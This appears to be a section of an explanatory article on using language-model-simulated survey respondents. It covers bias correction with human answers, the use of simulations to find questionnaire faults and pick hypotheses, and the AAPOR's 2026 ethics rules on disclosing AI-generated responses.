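The correction makes simulated answers agree on average with the human answers in the dataset. If the human answers are wrong or incomplete, the corrected estimate will be too.

Many people who answer the question about household furniture don't realise that a floor lamp counts. Suppose 40% of households bought furniture by the official definition, but only 30% say so. A model that applied the definition correctly would estimate 40%, and correcting it with the human answers would lower the estimate to 30%. An interviewer who heard "um, well, I bought a lamp" could have explained the definition, but the correction uses only the recorded "no".

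Refusals cause a similar problem. If 20 of the 200 people decline to answer, the pollster can measure the model's error only for the other 180, who may no longer be a random sample. If most of the 20 oppose the policy and prefer not to admit it, the corrected figure will overstate support.

Researchers can include hesitation in the correction if they record it. They could label each taped answer as hesitant or fluent, have a model predict the labels, and use the human data to correct the model's estimate of how many people hesitate. This would give a percentage for the population but wouldn't show which of the 5,000 simulated respondents should have hesitated or why. The model's predictions may also be poor, since *This human study did not involve human subjects* predicts that models will be worse at anticipating the effects of tone and gesture than reactions to written messages.

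### Testing the questions instead

Simulated respondents can find faults in a questionnaire even if they don't resemble people. If a survey sends people without children to a question about their children's school, a simulated respondent can expose the mistake whatever answer it gives. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) turn written study procedures into programs that researchers can run on simulated participants. The 12 social scientists who tried the system thought it could be useful for preparing studies, but stressed that the results can't substitute for human evidence.

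Hazra and colleagues use simulated respondents to look for different readings of a question. On a survey about AI-generated misinformation, they compared their system with a six-person pilot and with a language model that criticised the questionnaire without simulating anyone. Raters scored each criticism of the questions from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (serious).

| Source of criticism | Average score |
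|---|---|
| Simulated respondents | 2.44 |
| Language model alone | 2.31 |
| Six-person pilot | 1.53 |

The difference between the first two scores was not statistically significant, but the simulations found 49 worthwhile problems that the model alone missed, while the model alone found 11 that the simulations missed. The raters belonged to the research team and the study covered only one survey, so the result needs repeating. Asking six paid volunteers to criticise a questionnaire is also a weaker test than having a trained interviewer listen to people struggle with it.

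In a separate trial, the system found that a survey on women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia asked women who had no phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. The researcher recognised the fault and had already fixed similar problems during fieldwork. Researchers in the trial lowered the system's severity ratings about four times as often as they raised them. Of the 11 who reported how long the process took, five said using the system took longer than reviewing the study themselves and four said it was quicker.

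Simulations can also help researchers choose which hypotheses to test on people. Manning and colleagues' simulations predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, but the two they got wrong were among the smaller ones. Many effects in social science are small, so a researcher who tests only the hypotheses that succeed in simulation could discard good ones.

### Professional rules

Rothschild and colleagues wrote their report as a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters. They consider testing a questionnaire the safest use of simulated answers, filling in missing answers riskier, and replacing respondents the riskiest. They say researchers who replace respondents should ideally still survey some people, so that they can compare the simulated answers with human ones. The task force also warns against assuming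 that a model that does well at one task will do well at another.

In June 2026, AAPOR's members amended its ethics code, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). Under the new rules:

- AI-generated responses are not "participants", and researchers should not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI.
- Anyone who combines human and AI-generated answers must make clear to readers that not all participants were human.
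- Researchers must give the number of human responses and describe how they generated the others.
- They must state what they used AI for and at which steps they validated its output, or disclose that they don't know.

The pollster in the example would have to report 200 human responses and explain where the other 5,000 answers came from, and she couldn't call her study a survey of 5,200 adults. But the code doesn't specifically require her to report the correlation between the human and simulated answers, and without it, a client can't tell whether her effective sample size is 208 or 263. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the effective sample size, along with how many human answers were used to choose the model, correct it and check the final result. If she used interviews with another 100 people to choose among ten prompts, she would report those too.
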